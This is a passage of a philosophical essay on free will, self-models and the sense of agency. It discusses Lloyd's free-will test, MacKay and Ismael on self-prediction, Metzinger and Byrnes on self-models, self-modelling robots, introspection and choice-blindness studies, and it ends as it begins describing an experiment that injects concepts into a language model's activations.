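Lloyd turns this into a test, named after Turing's test of whether a machine can think. A system answers four questions about itself. If it answers yes to the first three and no to the last, it is likely to believe that it has free will.

| Question | Thermostat | Smartphone operating system | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I a decider? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a computer in principle simulate how I decide? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the brain obeys the known laws of physics |
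| Can I model myself and other deciders, at least in part? | No | Yes, given enough memory | Yes |
| Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? | No | No | No |

A thermostat has two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and is too simple to model anything. A phone's operating system decides which programs run and how much memory each program, including itself, gets. It has to run its scheduling algorithms to determine their results. Lloyd sees no reason programmers couldn't enable it to answer questions about this process, and he adds that it could pass the test without being conscious.

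Nearly everyone can predict some of their own decisions. A vegetarian, for example, knows that she will turn down the steak. The theorem justifies answering no to the fourth question only if the question is whether one can predict *all* of one's decisions. Lloyd says that a system that answers yes to all four questions is lying, but this is right only if the fourth question is read that way.

A trivial device wired to output "yes, yes, yes, no" would also pass. This doesn't trouble Lloyd, who intends the test for the system's own use and says that cheats hurt only themselves. A bigger problem is that a system can fail to foresee a decision without believing that it decides freely. A gambler who can't tell whether he will walk past the betting shop on his way home may take this as a sign that he is *not* in control. A phone might likewise register that it can't compute a decision early, yet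 form no belief about freedom.

### How much the theorem rules out

Lloyd sometimes states his result more strongly than the proof allows. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof shows only that no single method can predict every decider's answer to every problem with less effort than the decider. If a clerk has to add up a thousand even numbers and answer yes if the total is even, a colleague can predict her answer without adding anything. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* gives the example of a toddler who answers "no" to everything. Any parent can predict the next answer, even though toddlers do this to exercise their free will.

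The theorem also concerns the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a fast computer could simulate a slow brain and reach its decision first. Lloyd imagines a machine that tells people their decisions before they have made them, and expects they would find this demoralising.

His own example also counts against his argument. His wife presumably predicted his order from his past orders, which he knew as well as she did. If he had used the same method, he would have been right every time. The limits of computation therefore can't explain why his choice seemed open to him.

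Unpredictability is also not the same as control. When one pendulum hangs from another and both swing widely, their motion follows fixed laws but is chaotic. Nobody can predict it for long, because the slightest difference in how they are released soon produces a quite different pattern. The pendulums still don't control their motion, because they have no goals for it to depend on. A person can also be predictable and in control, like a father who would always pull his child out of the road. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, calls "unpredictable" a very poor reconstruction of "free" and observes that a decision doesn't become less free because an observer gets better at predicting it.

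A system could therefore pass the test and wrongly believe that it was free. Lloyd accepts this. He says compatibilists, who think free will is possible in a deterministic world, can take his theorems to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists, who think it is impossible in such a world, can take them to explain the illusion of it.

### Predictions that one is told

If Lloyd's wife had announced his order before he gave it, he could have ordered something else. The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay had based an account of free choice on this possibility half a century earlier. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) supposes that the brain is a mechanism and that a super-scientist can observe all of it. The scientist writes down a description of a man's brain and shows it to him. If it describes the part that controls his breathing, reading it may make him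 breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for that. If it describes the part that will register the description, the scientist can't allow for the effect, because reading the description will change what it describes. The description is accurate only while the scientist keeps it to himself, and the man would be wrong to believe it. MacKay calls this "logical indeterminacy".

MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* applies the argument to a choice between porridge and prunes. A silent observer might be able to predict the choice, but if he tells the chooser what he expects, he gives her a new opportunity to make up her mind. If he adjusts his prediction for the effect of telling her, he must also adjust for the effect of that adjustment, and so on without end. A sneeze that is well under way will happen whatever anyone predicts, and MacKay thinks this is how involuntary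 actions differ from voluntary ones.

In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) says that anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data is logically committed to accepting their predicted dates for future eclipses. He holds that no prediction of a person's own choice can commit her in this way.

Fink objects that a prediction might take its own effects into account. The observer would have to find a prediction that still comes true after the chooser hears it. Whether one exists depends on how the chooser reacts, as three imaginary guests at breakfast show.

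| Guest | If told "porridge" | If told "prunes" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porridge lover | Chooses porridge | Chooses porridge | "Porridge" |
| Agreeable guest | Chooses porridge | Chooses prunes | Either |
| Contrary guest | Chooses prunes | Chooses porridge | Neither |

Only the contrary guest falsifies every prediction of her breakfast. MacKay is still right that the agreeable guest need not believe "porridge", since "prunes" would have come true if the observer had said that. But the porridge lover is a counterexample, because she chooses porridge voluntarily even though she would be right to believe "porridge" and wrong to doubt it, just as with an eclipse. MacKay could reply that she can falsify the prediction if she wants to, whereas nobody can choose not to sneeze. That is true, but then her choice is voluntary because it depends on what she wants, and we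 can describe this kind of control without mentioning predictions.

### Why a choice is open to the person making it

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, thinks that Lloyd didn't need to appeal to computation. Her example is a box that flashes red if you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, and green if you feed it the prediction that it will flash red. The box is simple and deterministic, and an onlooker who sees what you feed it can easily predict which light will flash. But you can't feed the box a correct prediction, however powerful your computer is. People can do the same. If you could simulate your own decision quickly and perfectly, you could then act against the result. Lloyd's contrary decider also works this way, and speed matters there only because it has to run the predictor itself.

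This seems to conflict with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence which knew the position and motion of everything in a deterministic universe could predict the universe's whole future. It should therefore be able to predict what the box will do, even if it had to announce the prediction. Ismael answers that no such intelligence could exist inside the universe. Fixed laws guarantee a prediction only from the *complete* state of the world, and nobody inside the world can collect that. However much someone learns, an influence they don't yet know about may arrive before the event. So determinism doesn't imply that anyone could give you an infallible prediction of your next choice.

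Ismael also explains what openness consists in. If you ask a computer "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", it can't display a correct answer. But if you ask "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays is correct. It needs no evidence, so it can select whichever answer will have the best effects. Ismael regards a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind. Other people need evidence to judge what a woman will decide, but if she asks herself the same question, whatever she decides will be the right answer. She also can't learn her decision by waiting, because there is no decision until she makes it.

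Once she has decided, she can predict the future to the extent that it depends on her decision. If she decides to raise her right hand now, she can be almost sure that it will go up. If she decides to exercise more this month, she should be less confident that she will. None of her decisions give her evidence about whether the sun will rise.

A person making a decision treats her choice as if it could take any value, while a psychologist may treat the same choice as the effect of her upbringing. Ismael argues in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* that these two views don't conflict. Similarly, a mechanic who wants to understand a camshaft studies how it would respond to any input, even though the other parts of an assembled engine restrict the input it actually gets. This suggests a more charitable reading of Schwarz's robot, whose database omits the causes of its commands. The robot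 can leave those causes out while making a choice without representing its commands as uncaused.

However, a self-fulfilling prediction is not always a decision. An insomniac who thinks "I won't sleep tonight" may stay awake because she thinks it, but she based that belief on evidence from other nights and didn't choose it for its effects. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) separates the two much as Anscombe did, by whether a person relies on evidence that something will happen or on reasons for making it happen.

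Hieronymi also denies that a choice must be uncertain to be open. Suppose your best friend tells you that you will adopt a child. You trust her judgement and become certain that she is right, but you haven't yet decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you need not set her prediction aside, and you will probably trust it more. The contrary thesis is that someone who is choosing never gives any of her options a probability of zero or one. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* rejects that thesis as it stands but calls the exceptions trivial, which the adoption case hardly is.

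For Hieronymi, the future is open to a person where it depends on her decision, so an outcome can also be uncertain without being open. Hieronymi imagines someone with a genetic condition who has a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness, whatever she does. The person doesn't know what will happen, but she has nothing to decide about it.

People can still predict some of their own choices. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have a responsibility to account for the ways they are likely to go wrong. A professor who knows that he always puts off writing reviews should probably turn down the next one. He still has a choice despite his prediction, because he would write the review if he resolved to and stuck to it.

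If an outcome's being open means that it depends on one's decision, people can be wrong about which outcomes are open. A pedestrian may deliberate about pressing a crossing button that doesn't work and find that she can't foresee whether she will press it, but the traffic doesn't depend on her decision.

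## Whether a model of oneself is enough for a sense of agency

A phone's operating system passes Lloyd's test partly because it can model itself. Suppose a drifting buoy carries a small computer that holds a model of the buoy's weight, shape and position. The computer uses this model, the wind and the currents to forecast where the buoy will be tomorrow, and it is usually right. The buoy has a self-model, but it has no rudder or motor and so controls nothing. If it had a sense of agency, that sense would be false, and better forecasts wouldn't change this.

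The float valve in a toilet cistern regulates the water level without representing itself. Rising water lifts a float, which shuts the valve. If a plumber bends the float's arm, the cistern fills to a different level. The valve has no goals in the ordinary sense, but some far more capable machines also work without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes robots that respond to damage by modelling their own dynamics from robots that search for an effective way of moving without modelling themselves first. A robot that loses a foot can learn to limp by either method.

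Even a system with both a self-model and a means of steering may lack a sense of agency. If the engineers added a rudder to the buoy, and a separate circuit to steer it towards the nearest light, the buoy could both steer and forecast its own position. But the forecasts would not affect the steering, and nothing in the buoy would distinguish a turn caused by the rudder from one caused by a gust. Theorists disagree about what else a sense of agency requires.

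### A model that nobody can see as a model

Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, holds that there are no selves in the world, only organisms, some of which have conscious self-models. Such a model produces the experience of being a self when it is *transparent*, meaning that the system cannot recognise it as a model. A woman who looks at a book just sees a book. She doesn't notice her brain constructing an image of it, because she can't attend to the early stages of that process. In the same way, she experiences her body, moods and thoughts as herself rather than as the contents of a representation.

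Transparency does this only in a system that already meets the other conditions for consciousness. At a minimum, many processes, such as attention and the choice of actions, must be able to use the same information at once, and the system must represent what it experiences as happening now. Metzinger thinks a system that met these conditions and had a transparent model of the world, but no self-model, would experience a world with nobody in it. A transparent self-model adds someone to whom the world appears. Agency arises when the system also represents a relation between itself and an object or goal, as in "I am someone now deciding to get up and get some more juice". A system without a stable self-model couldn't represent that relation, because it would have no stable representation of itself to relate to the object or goal.

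*Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) gives the example of Philip, a man who felt that his missing left arm was still there but frozen in an awkward position. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, who treated him, had him put his right hand beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been, and told him to move both hands. Philip then felt the missing arm move. He knew that he had no left arm and was looking at a mirror, but knowing this did not make the arm feel like part of a model.

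The theory also explains why some patients with brain damage don't notice their deficits. Metapsychology's review of Metzinger's *Being No One* describes two possibilities. The damaged brain may be unable to update its self-model, or it may have updated the model in a form that the patient can't attend to. Either way, the patient sincerely reports that nothing is wrong. Such reports are hard to explain if people can't be mistaken about their own minds.

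Metzinger's critics have mostly attacked his claim that there are no selves. He writes that the self is a process rather than a thing, and *The Problem With Metzinger* objects that "process" is itself a philosophical notion, which he has to defend like any other. His argument also has a gap, because a self-model can represent something real, just as a map of Paris does. It can represent the organism, which does control its arms. Metzinger accepts that organisms exist but denies that an organism is a self, so his conclusion depends on what he requires of a self.

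A more important difficulty is that the buoy can't recognise its self-model as a model either, because it can't recognise anything. Transparency therefore explains why a conscious self-model seems to be a self, but the model is conscious mainly because of the other conditions. Metzinger himself says that parts of the self-model can be active without being conscious.

### Byrnes's Active Self

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people's self-models include the concept of an inner decider that is the source of their choices. He calls this decider the Active Self and argues that the brain builds the concept as it learns to predict things.

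A rock soon becomes predictable, and people learn to ignore the static on an untuned television, but a live mouse's movements matter and remain surprising. According to Byrnes, the brain treats this unpredictability as a property of the mouse rather than a gap in the observer's knowledge. Sometimes the brain can predict an outcome but not the exact movements that lead to it, as when someone watches a man drink coffee and expects the cup to reach his mouth without knowing the path his hand will take. The brain then also represents the man as wanting the coffee.

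The brain encounters the same pattern in its own activity. A person finds the thought of going to the beach attractive, and plans for getting there come to mind. She can't predict which plans will occur to her, but she often ends up at the beach. Her brain explains this by positing something inside her that wants to go and decides to. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* explains that the concept of this decider rules out any prior cause. That is why people can feel deflated when they learn that an empty stomach makes them want food by releasing a hormone called ghrelin, which seems to be a rival to them as the cause.

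The concept also affects which of her motives a person counts as her own. A woman lying in bed says she wants to get up but can't, because the pillow is so soft. On Byrnes's account, her brain produces two thoughts that attract her. One is about *herself* getting up, so she attributes it to the Active Self. The other is just about the pillow, so it seems like an outside force holding her back.

If Byrnes is right, people could lose the concept and go on acting much as before. He cites interviews with people who had meditated extensively and said they had no sense of agency and were watching life unfold, yet many of them were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. They seem to have kept control of what they did without sensing it, although their reports may concern only the conscious sense of agency. They could presumably still tell whether they or somebody else had pressed a key.

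Byrnes concludes that the Active Self corresponds to nothing real. This follows if the concept is of a decider without causes, but Horgan would deny that people experience themselves as uncaused when they act. A concept that allows the decider to have causes might correspond to the person herself, whose goals do affect what happens. Some of Byrnes's readers said they looked for an inner decider and found none. He claims only that most people have the concept, and nobody has surveyed how many do.

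Another reader accepted Byrnes's explanation of why people talk about free will but thought that he had only partly explained why they claim to be conscious. People say that they see a continuous picture, with colours and depth, as well as having information about their surroundings, and the reader wanted to know what in the brain leads them to say so. Byrnes replied that visual information occupies particular areas of the cortex and has its own effects on memory and motivation, which is why seeing seems different from having a hunch. He added that once we have listed all the properties we associate with consciousness, there is nothing left to ask with "But is it really conscious?", just as there is nothing more to being a carrot than having a carrot's properties.

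The reader answered with a story about a chemist who hands a botanist a plastic carrot with the right shape, colour, texture and even taste. The botanist says it isn't a plant, because it won't grow. The chemist had copied many properties but not the one that mattered. The reader claimed only that Byrnes hadn't yet explained the details of what people report, not that his approach must fail. Byrnes said he hadn't thought much about why there is experience at all and still found the question confusing.

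His theory is therefore better at explaining a belief than a feeling. It does suggest that a system that believes it decides things might need to model its own decisions without being able to predict them in detail. The buoy has no decisions to model, so its self-model would not need to include a decider.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers have built machines whose self-models guide their behaviour. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two sensors for the tilt of its body.

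The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the record, and searched for a movement for which their predictions differed as much as possible. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the models. After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to design a way of walking, which the robot tried out on the floor.

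Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two others that used random movements, running each 30 times. They then shortened one of the robot's legs and ran all three again. The errors in the table are averages.

| | Random movements, modelling at the end | Random movements, modelling after each | Movements chosen using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right structure | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
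| Error of the model before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

Choosing informative movements clearly helped, but the method still found the right structure in fewer than half of its runs. For the walking tests, the researchers used the model from the most successful run. Unlike random movements, the gaits it produced moved the robot forward, though not always as far as the model predicted. After the damage, the program found the shortened leg and designed a limp. This task was easier because the program could change only the limb sizes in its model, not how the limbs were connected.

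The earlier robot had no other body to confuse with its own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed camera to show a humanoid robot with 29 joints alongside another body. Nobody told the robot which body was its own. Its joint angles should match one of the bodies in the current picture but usually neither body in a picture from another moment, and the robot's program learned from this difference. The program then identified the right body 99.7 per cent of the time when the other was a person, and 99.5 per cent of the time in a simulation with two identical robots, where appearance could not help.

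The program used the bodies it had picked out to learn which points in space the robot would occupy for any set of joint angles. Using this model, the robot reached for a small lamp, and in 44 of 50 trials its hand came within 100 millimetres, close enough to switch the lamp on. It also reached the lamp through a round hole in a board in 10 of 14 trials. The self-model depended heavily on identifying the right body. When Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the training pictures, the model included a second body where the other agent stood. With half the labels wrong, the model's overlap with the robot's real shape fell from 0.90 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

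Chen and colleagues define the self as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. This is closer to a sense of ownership than to a sense of agency. If an engineer bent the robot's arm, the joint sensors would still agree with the picture, and the robot would correctly identify the arm as its own, but the comparison wouldn't show who had moved it.

*Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to monitoring its own actions. A general-purpose model that handles images and text chooses the robot's commands, consulting a partial model of the body before each action. The system then checks the observed response. If it later corrects its estimate of the body, it can reinterpret earlier attempts without changing the record of what happened. For example, if the gripper turns out to be longer than estimated, the system can revise its estimate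 of where the gripper was at the start of an earlier miss.

These self-models can work or look right without being accurate. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit pictures of a robot well and still be wrong about how its joints move, so they also measured where a real arm ended up. Their model's predictions had a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred images and cluttered backgrounds cause further errors. They call machines of this kind "self-aware robots", but they measured how well the robots predicted their shape, planned movements and recovered from damage.

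### Does the limping robot sense that it acts?

On a functional view, Bongard's robot may already have a sense of agency when it loses part of a leg and limps across the floor, since it records each movement it makes and uses the record. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make up agency to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They count even a sponge larva as a modest agent, because it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, and also a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. The limping robot has most of these capacities to some degree, though its engineers decided that it should walk.

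Chai and Railton's list concerns agency, but a *sense* of agency requires something more specific. A lift may log its journeys and use the log to decide where to wait, but few people would say that it senses itself acting. A more demanding test is whether a system can distinguish what it did from what happened to it. If a visitor lifted one corner of the robot during a test movement, the program could explain the tilt only by changing its model of the robot's body, so it would attribute the tilt to the robot's legs. The robot records that it issued a command, but it can't distinguish the command's effects from other events that follow. To do so, it would need a comparator, or something that does the same job, and a way to represent outside causes.

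Another proposal is that the self-model must guide action. This rules out the buoy, even with its rudder, but not the limping robot, which would walk differently if its self-model represented four intact legs. The requirement also fits Metzinger's description of the self-model as something an organism activates, for instance on waking, to control its interactions with the world.

A self-model that guides action is still not enough for a sense of agency. The robot's model influences every step but represents only its limbs and how they connect. A car that parks itself may likewise use a model of its own length without representing itself as doing anything. For a functional sense of agency, the self-model should also include the system's own commands and distinguish their effects from other events. Engineers could build a robot with such a model without settling whether it was conscious.

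Some people would say that such a robot still senses nothing, because a sense of agency requires consciousness. A conscious sense of agency does require it, by definition, but it is harder to say whether more of the right organisation would make the robot conscious. According to Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015), one scientist called the behaviour of Bongard's robot a form of consciousness when it first appeared. Bongard said it was an open question whether people and animals are conscious in a similar way, by rehearsing actions with an image of themselves.

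Metzinger's conditions would exclude the robot as it stands. It has nothing like a single model of the world that attention, thought and action all draw on. It also keeps 15 rival self-models and measures how much they disagree, so its program treats them as hypotheses, whereas people can't help taking their self-model for themselves. But his conditions concern how a system represents and uses information, so a machine might be able to meet them. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, calls the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness "dubious", but accepts that the question is empirical.

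Enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity of living things, require life instead. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises one version of this view, in which an agent must establish its own boundary, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. The limping robot arguably regulates its exchanges, but engineers decided what counts as part of it, and it loses nothing by falling over. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hila, 2025) presents a related account that, unlike the comparator model, does not require a precise match between predicted and actual sensations.

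Life and consciousness are different requirements, since a bacterium is alive but probably not conscious. The enactivists' point about norms is somewhat persuasive, because it explains why success can matter to an animal but not to a valve. It is less clear why an agent's norms must come from staying alive. A robot that returned to its charger before its battery ran out would also be regulating its own continued operation. Enactivists can reply that recharging doesn't rebuild the robot the way a living body rebuilds itself, but they would still have to show why rebuilding oneself is necessary for registering that one has acted.

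The most demanding answer is that a system must take its acts as its own commitments. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that we hold someone morally responsible only for what expresses a commitment, which is why we blame a liar but not a person who injures somebody during an epileptic seizure. To have commitments, an agent must be able to take its actions as its own, and its states must mean something to the agent itself. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

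Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure then selects one, often partly at random. This randomness varies the output without making it a choice. For Keshet, a choice requires an agent that responds to reasons and regards its actions as its own, though the choice can still be determined. A language model might generate arguments for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, and Keshet says the model couldn't reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

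Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this doesn't show that nothing in the model responds to reasons. The model calculates the probabilities before sampling, and describing that calculation as statistics doesn't settle whether it weighs reasons, just as describing a person's neurons firing wouldn't settle whether the person does. Researchers can test whether a model can notice that it has contradicted itself and withdraw one of the claims. Rousse's account of what it takes to be answerable for a belief suggests how. Being answerable includes keeping to a claim over time, noticing when it conflicts with other claims or new evidence, revising it because it was mistaken, and explaining all this to others. Rousse stresses that a system might change what it says in response to new input without treating its earlier claim as an error.

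The limping robot comes slightly closer than Keshet's thermometer to being mistaken and not just faulty. Its estimate of a leg's length affects how it walks, and its program can use the body's tilt to detect and correct an error in that estimate. By contrast, Keshet argues that language models trained only on text have no contact with the things their words stand for. But the robot still can't explain its gait, promise to take more care, or disown a step it has taken, so it owns nothing in Keshet's sense.

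This disqualifies it from blame, but a sense of agency doesn't require ownership of that kind. Rousse's example of a creature that can't make commitments is a cat, which runs to the kitchen when it hears the tin opener but can't ask itself whether the sound is good evidence of food. The cat can presumably still tell jumping off a table from being pushed. A toddler who knocks over a tower of bricks and looks round in delight seems to know that she did it, years before anyone would hold her to a promise.

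## What a report of control proves

Most experiments on the sense of agency depend on what people report, and outside the laboratory a report is often the only direct evidence of what another person intended. A toddler can knock over her tower on purpose before she is able to say that she meant to, and a language model can write "I meant to do that" whether or not anything in it resembles an intention. How good a report is as evidence depends on how it is connected to the act.

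### From the words to the act

Suppose an office worker turns up the thermostat, the room gets warmer, and she says, "I warmed the room." A listener has to take three steps to conclude that she controlled the temperature, and he could go wrong at each.

When a woman says she warmed a room by turning a dial, a listener who believes her makes three assumptions. He first assumes that she is sincere, though she may be joking or taking credit for a colleague's work. He then assumes that she is right about her own motive, and turned the dial because she wanted a warmer room. But she may have forgotten that her manager told her to turn it up, and now think it was her own idea. Finally, he assumes that turning the dial warmed the room. If the dial isn't wired to anything and a timer turned on the heating, she didn't warm the room, even if she is sincere and right about her intention.

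Inferring belief from words is especially doubtful with a language model, because it has learned from text in which people describe their own actions and could be imitating that text. But we can ask whether its report is *grounded* without deciding whether the model believes anything. A report is grounded if it would have been different had the state it describes been different. A recorded voice in a lift that announces "doors closing" is grounded if the door motor triggers it, but not if it just plays every thirty seconds, even when the doors happen to be closing.

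### How far a report should change one's mind

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the weight of a report exactly. Let C mean that the agent had control and R that she reports having had it. In its odds form, the rule is

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

The left side is the odds that the agent has control after we hear her report. The right side is the odds before the report multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often she makes the report when she has control divided by how often she makes it when she doesn't.

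In a hypothetical driving game, the computer secretly takes over the steering on half the bends. After each bend, the player says whether she steered. Ruth and Clare both say they steered on 90 per cent of the bends where they did, but their answers differ for the bends the computer steered.

| | Ruth | Clare |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I steered" when she did | 90% | 90% |
| Says "I steered" when the computer did | 30% | 90% |
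| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Odds of control before the report | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds of control after the report | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability of control after the report | 75% | 50% |

Neither Clare's report nor her silence is evidence of whether she steered, although she may be sincere and recognises her own steering as often as Ruth does. When Ruth doesn't claim a bend, the odds that she steered it are 10 to 70, so the probability falls to 12.5 per cent, whereas it stays at 50 per cent when Clare doesn't claim one.

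Even when Ruth reports control, it can still be less likely than not that she had it. If she steers only one bend in five, the odds that she steered a given bend start at 1 to 4, and her report raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. Asking her again about the same bend won't help much, because anything that misled her the first time will probably mislead her again.

We can't get these percentages from the reports alone. We also have to know who steered, and that requires a test of control that doesn't rely on what the player says.

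### Changing the goal

The most direct test of control is to change the agent's goal and see whether the action changes. Suppose that before each fork in the road, a coin toss decides whether a message that only Ruth can see tells her to go left or right. If the car goes left 95 per cent of the time after a "left" message and 5 per cent of the time after a "right" message, the difference of 90 percentage points measures how much the car's direction depends on her goal. If the car goes left half the time after either message, she has no control over its direction, however strongly she feels that she does.

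The coin matters because goals and outcomes can share a cause. If Ruth chose for herself, she might want to go left whenever the left-hand road looked wider, and the computer might also steer toward wider roads. The car would then go where she wanted without her steering it. The privacy of the message matters too. When a facilitator holds a typist's hand over a keyboard and both hear the question, a correct answer could come from either of them. A question that only the typist knows would help show whose answer it is.

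The test can still miss control that exists. A player told to go left may not want to, and if she ignores the messages, she will seem not to control a car that she is in fact steering. The test also measures control only over what the experimenter records. If the computer corrects every wrong turn, Ruth's hands still follow her goal, but the car's direction does not depend on that goal.

### The stockings on the right

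People are often asked why they made a choice, as well as whether they made it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's explanations rarely come from observing their own thinking. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

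In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various things. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the experimenters suggested that the word pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some words nobody reported an influence, while for another, 2.44 times as many students reported one as the pair had probably influenced.

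Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions with a theory about what usually causes what. If so, an outsider with the same theories should answer them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive, academically outstanding, having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and having been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant and said how much each of these five factors had affected their judgement. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such facts would affect a judgement of their own.

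The table gives correlations, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

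The correlations make the experiment look like stronger evidence for this than it is. Each one compares group averages for just five factors, so it can't show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson also admit choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions were no better than the participants'. They accept that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never observe such processes.

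*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. It argues that the proper target of introspection is the decision process itself, not the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the knit of the four pairs and settled on the last, without knowing that the order in which she looked at them had swayed her choice. This defends introspection by narrowing what it covers, but the shopper's report would still mislead anyone trying to predict what she would buy if the stockings were rearranged.

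Newer evidence also suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also identified exactly which method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had expected them to know substantially less about the weights. People seem to be fairly good at reporting how they compared the options, but much worse at noticing influences that don't look like reasons.

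The shopper who doesn't know why she chose the rightmost pair may still have controlled her hand. If she had wanted the leftmost pair, she would have picked it up. So a person can have control over carrying out a choice without knowing what led to it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenters secretly gave them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Hall and Johansson called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they presented it as a way to continue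 Nisbett and Wilson's research.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. The reasons people gave for the wrong photograph also showed no less emotion, detail or confidence than the reasons they gave for the right one.

The effect extends to taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, set up a tasting stall where shoppers compared two jams or two teas. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to try their favourite again and explain their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod, they detected no more than half.

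These explanations are confabulations, sincere but false accounts that people make up without knowing it. They are also ungrounded, because they depend on the jam the shopper is tasting rather than the choice she made a minute earlier. Suppose shoppers always accept a jam they did choose. Since they also accept a switched jam at least two-thirds of the time, Bayes's rule implies that a shopper's acceptance multiplies the odds that she chose the jam by at most 1.5 (1 divided by 2/3). Outside the experiment, we can usually believe a shopper who says she chose her jam, but mostly because nobody is switching the jams.

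People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected the outcome they wanted, with great confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect movement. This also changed their later preferences. So people may judge whether an outcome was their choice partly by checking whether they made the right movement, even when they can see that the outcome is right.

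### A model that disowns a word

With a language model, experimenters can go further and change the internal state that a report is supposed to describe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern that stands for "bread" by recording the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average activations for other words. He could then insert the concept by adding this pattern to the activations while the model processed unrelated text.

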